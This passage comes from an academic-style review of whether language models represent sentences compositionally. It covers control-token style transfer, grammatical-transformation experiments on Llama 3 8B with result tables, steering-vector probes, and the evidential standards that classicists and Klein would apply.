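The middle row is the real test of recombination, because this model had learned each change but had never seen two together. Lyu and colleagues found that it usually made only one of them. When they asked for a new tense and a new voice, it tended to change only the tense. The top row did much better on the second task, so a GPT-2 model could make these changes when it made each in a separate pass.

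Lyu and colleagues say that learning a separate representation for each control token gives style variables that users can combine as they like. The middle row counts against this, because the model had separate tokens for tense and voice but could not use them together until it was trained on combinations. Separate controls don't guarantee separate operations inside the network, just as a separate style label didn't keep style out of the encodings in earlier rewriting systems.

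Even the best results here provide little evidence about compositional meaning. In one example listed as a success, "the bond market was unmoved by the economic statistics" became "the bond market is unmoved". The model removed "by the economic statistics", but it put the sentence in the present tense, although the paper labels the task as a change to the past. Neither change required the model to track who did what to whom. The passive changes do require this, but a model's BLEU score hardly drops if it swaps the two nouns.

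### Combining grammatical transformations

Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, ran a similar test with a larger model and with sentence transformations taken from a theory of grammar. One of these, noun-phrase raising, turns "It seems that John is honest" into "John seems to be honest". Others form passives and questions. The researchers used another language model to write about 19,100 examples of ten single transformations and 3,881 examples of two in a row, such as a passive followed by a question.

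They then trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA and tested it on two pairs of transformations it had never seen together. In some tests they provided the intermediate sentence, the result of the first transformation. They counted an answer as a near match if the Jaccard index between its words and those of the correct answer was at least 0.8.

| Test | Exact match | Near match |
|---|---|---|
| Single transformations | 96.4% | 98.8% |
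| Familiar pairs | 0% | 87.0% |
| Familiar pairs, with intermediate sentence | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| New pairs | 0% | 45.8% |
| New pairs, with intermediate sentence | 4.9% | 9.9% |

In the bottom row, only one transformation remains once the model has the intermediate sentence. The model performs single transformations correctly 96.4% of the time, but here its accuracy falls to 4.9%. This suggests that it had learned the label for each pair as a new instruction, not as a request for two things it already knew how to do. Chen and colleagues similarly describe double transformations as partly behaving like longer single ones.

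The exact-match scores of zero need more caution. A model that gets 87% near matches and no exact matches may be making a small, regular error, or the scoring may not fit the form of its answers. The near matches are no better as evidence about meaning, because the Jaccard index gives a perfect 1 to "The dog was bitten by the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog", which have exactly the same words.

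The examples also don't always keep the content fixed. One transformation turns "The book on the table disappeared" into "The book disappeared on the table". The phrase "on the table" identifies the book in the first sentence but most naturally describes where it disappeared in the second. A model that performed this transformation correctly would have learned a rule about word order that can change the meaning.

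Chen and colleagues also examined the networks' hidden states. For each transformation, they subtracted the average hidden state of the original sentence from that of the transformed one, as researchers do to make a steering vector. The differences formed a distinct cluster for each transformation, and in the trained Llama model, a linear probe separated the transformations almost perfectly. The model still failed to combine them in new ways, so separable representations don't show that a model can compose what they represent.

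Llama 3 8B is a small model, and the researchers had only about 500 examples of each pair, so these results don't set a limit for larger models. Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not carry over. The study shows what one kind of training failed to produce. A stronger model might well combine all ten transformations from a prompt, but we would then need to rule out that its training data had included the combinations, since passive questions, for example, are not rare in English.

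One way around this problem is to vary how likely the correct answer is. A rule for making passives should work as well on "The man bit the dog" as on "The dog bit the man". If a model fails more often when the right answer is an unlikely sentence, its rewriting depends partly on what people tend to write. *What do Language Models Model?* (Klein, 2025) cites 2024 work by McCoy and colleagues that similarly ties language models' performance to the examples in their training data. Such failures would be evidence against a purely mechanical rule, but not against compositional representation. A model could correctly represent who bit whom and still choose the likelier sentence, because it learned to predict likely text.

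### What each side would accept as evidence

A strict classicist, following Fodor and McLaughlin, would want to find the parts of a sentence inside the model. When the model processes "The nurse did not say that every patient had left", some internal state should stand for "every patient had left". The same state should occur when that clause appears alone, and the rewrite should depend on it. A casual rewrite that keeps the meaning wouldn't be enough. Neither would a probe that recovers the clause from a mixture, since we can also recover "dog" from Smolensky's table.

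Transformers come a little closer than Chalmers's network did to having the same part recur in different sentences, because they keep a separate hidden state for every token. A sentence containing "patient" always has a state at that word's position. But attention mixes in information from other words, so the state differs from one sentence to another. Whether these states count as the same part depends on how much variation a classicist will tolerate.

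Russin and colleagues and Millière and Buckner allow that networks could behave compositionally without classical symbols, so the natural test of their view is the swap from the tensor product example. Researchers would look for an edit that exchanges the nurse and the patient in the model's representation, then ask the model for a casual rewrite. The output should be something like "The patient didn't say all the nurses had cleared out". The same edit should work for other pairs, such as a lawyer and a witness, including pairs the researchers did not use to find it, without changing the style.

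A second edit should move the negation from "say" to "every patient", deliberately producing the meaning of the faulty rewrite. If researchers can do this without changing the nurse, the patient or the style, the model represents what the negation applies to. The dual-route experiments came close to providing this kind of evidence for the meanings of single words, but did not test roles or negation.

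Klein would set a different standard, because he thinks that transformers have the wrong kind of format for human language. He sorts formats by the operations they support and by what those operations keep the same:

- A sublinear format, such as a set, has no order.
- A linear format, such as a list, keeps its items in one fixed order.
- A supralinear format, such as a graph, has more structure than that.

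The sentence "Every patient had not left" can mean that all the patients stayed or that only some of them left. Both readings have the same words in the same order, so a system that used only word order could not represent them differently. A tree can distinguish them by placing "not" below "every" for the first reading and above it for the second.

Klein takes it from cognitive science that people process language in a supralinear format. He argues that a transformer's residual stream, the running sum of hidden states that each layer updates, supports a linear format at best. He suggests that transformers have instead learned shortcuts that imitate a simple machine stepping through a finite number of states. On his view, they have learned to use language, but by very different means from ours. Klein archived the paper as a draft and said he wasn't entirely happy with it, although he stands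 by the general argument. It deals with simple transformers and takes its examples from OpenAI's first GPT.

Klein's own account of formats doesn't rule out a supralinear format built on a linear base, just as a plain grid of numbers doesn't rule out Smolensky's bindings. Programmers routinely build graphs from simpler formats by adding operations that keep the structure intact, and Klein calls the results derived formats. But he argues that carrying the information isn't enough. A picture of a graph shows all its connections, but we can't add a connection to the picture and rely on the right nodes appearing with it.

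For the nurse sentence, Klein would want operations that preserve what the negation applies to, not just a probe that can read it. If we replace "every patient had left" with any other clause, the negation should still apply to "say". If we put the whole sentence inside another, as in "The doctor denied that the nurse did not say that every patient had left", each negative should keep its place. A machine with a fixed number of states can follow a chain like this to any length, because each verb and its negative come before the next clause begins. But it must eventually fail as more clauses are nested in the middle of others, as in "The patient that the nurse that the doctor called did not see had left". People also lose track of such sentences after a few levels, so the depth at which a model fails won't show on its own which kind of format it has.

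The same result could meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose one edit swapped the nurse and the patient, in sentences of every kind, without changing the style. That would satisfy the ordinary meaning of compositional representation, since the model would be reusing the same parts in different roles. Aydede would count it towards a language of thought, while Fodor and McLaughlin would still ask whether the parts were actually present. Klein would ask what else the model could do with them. A style vector that made the nurse sentence casual would meet none of these standards.
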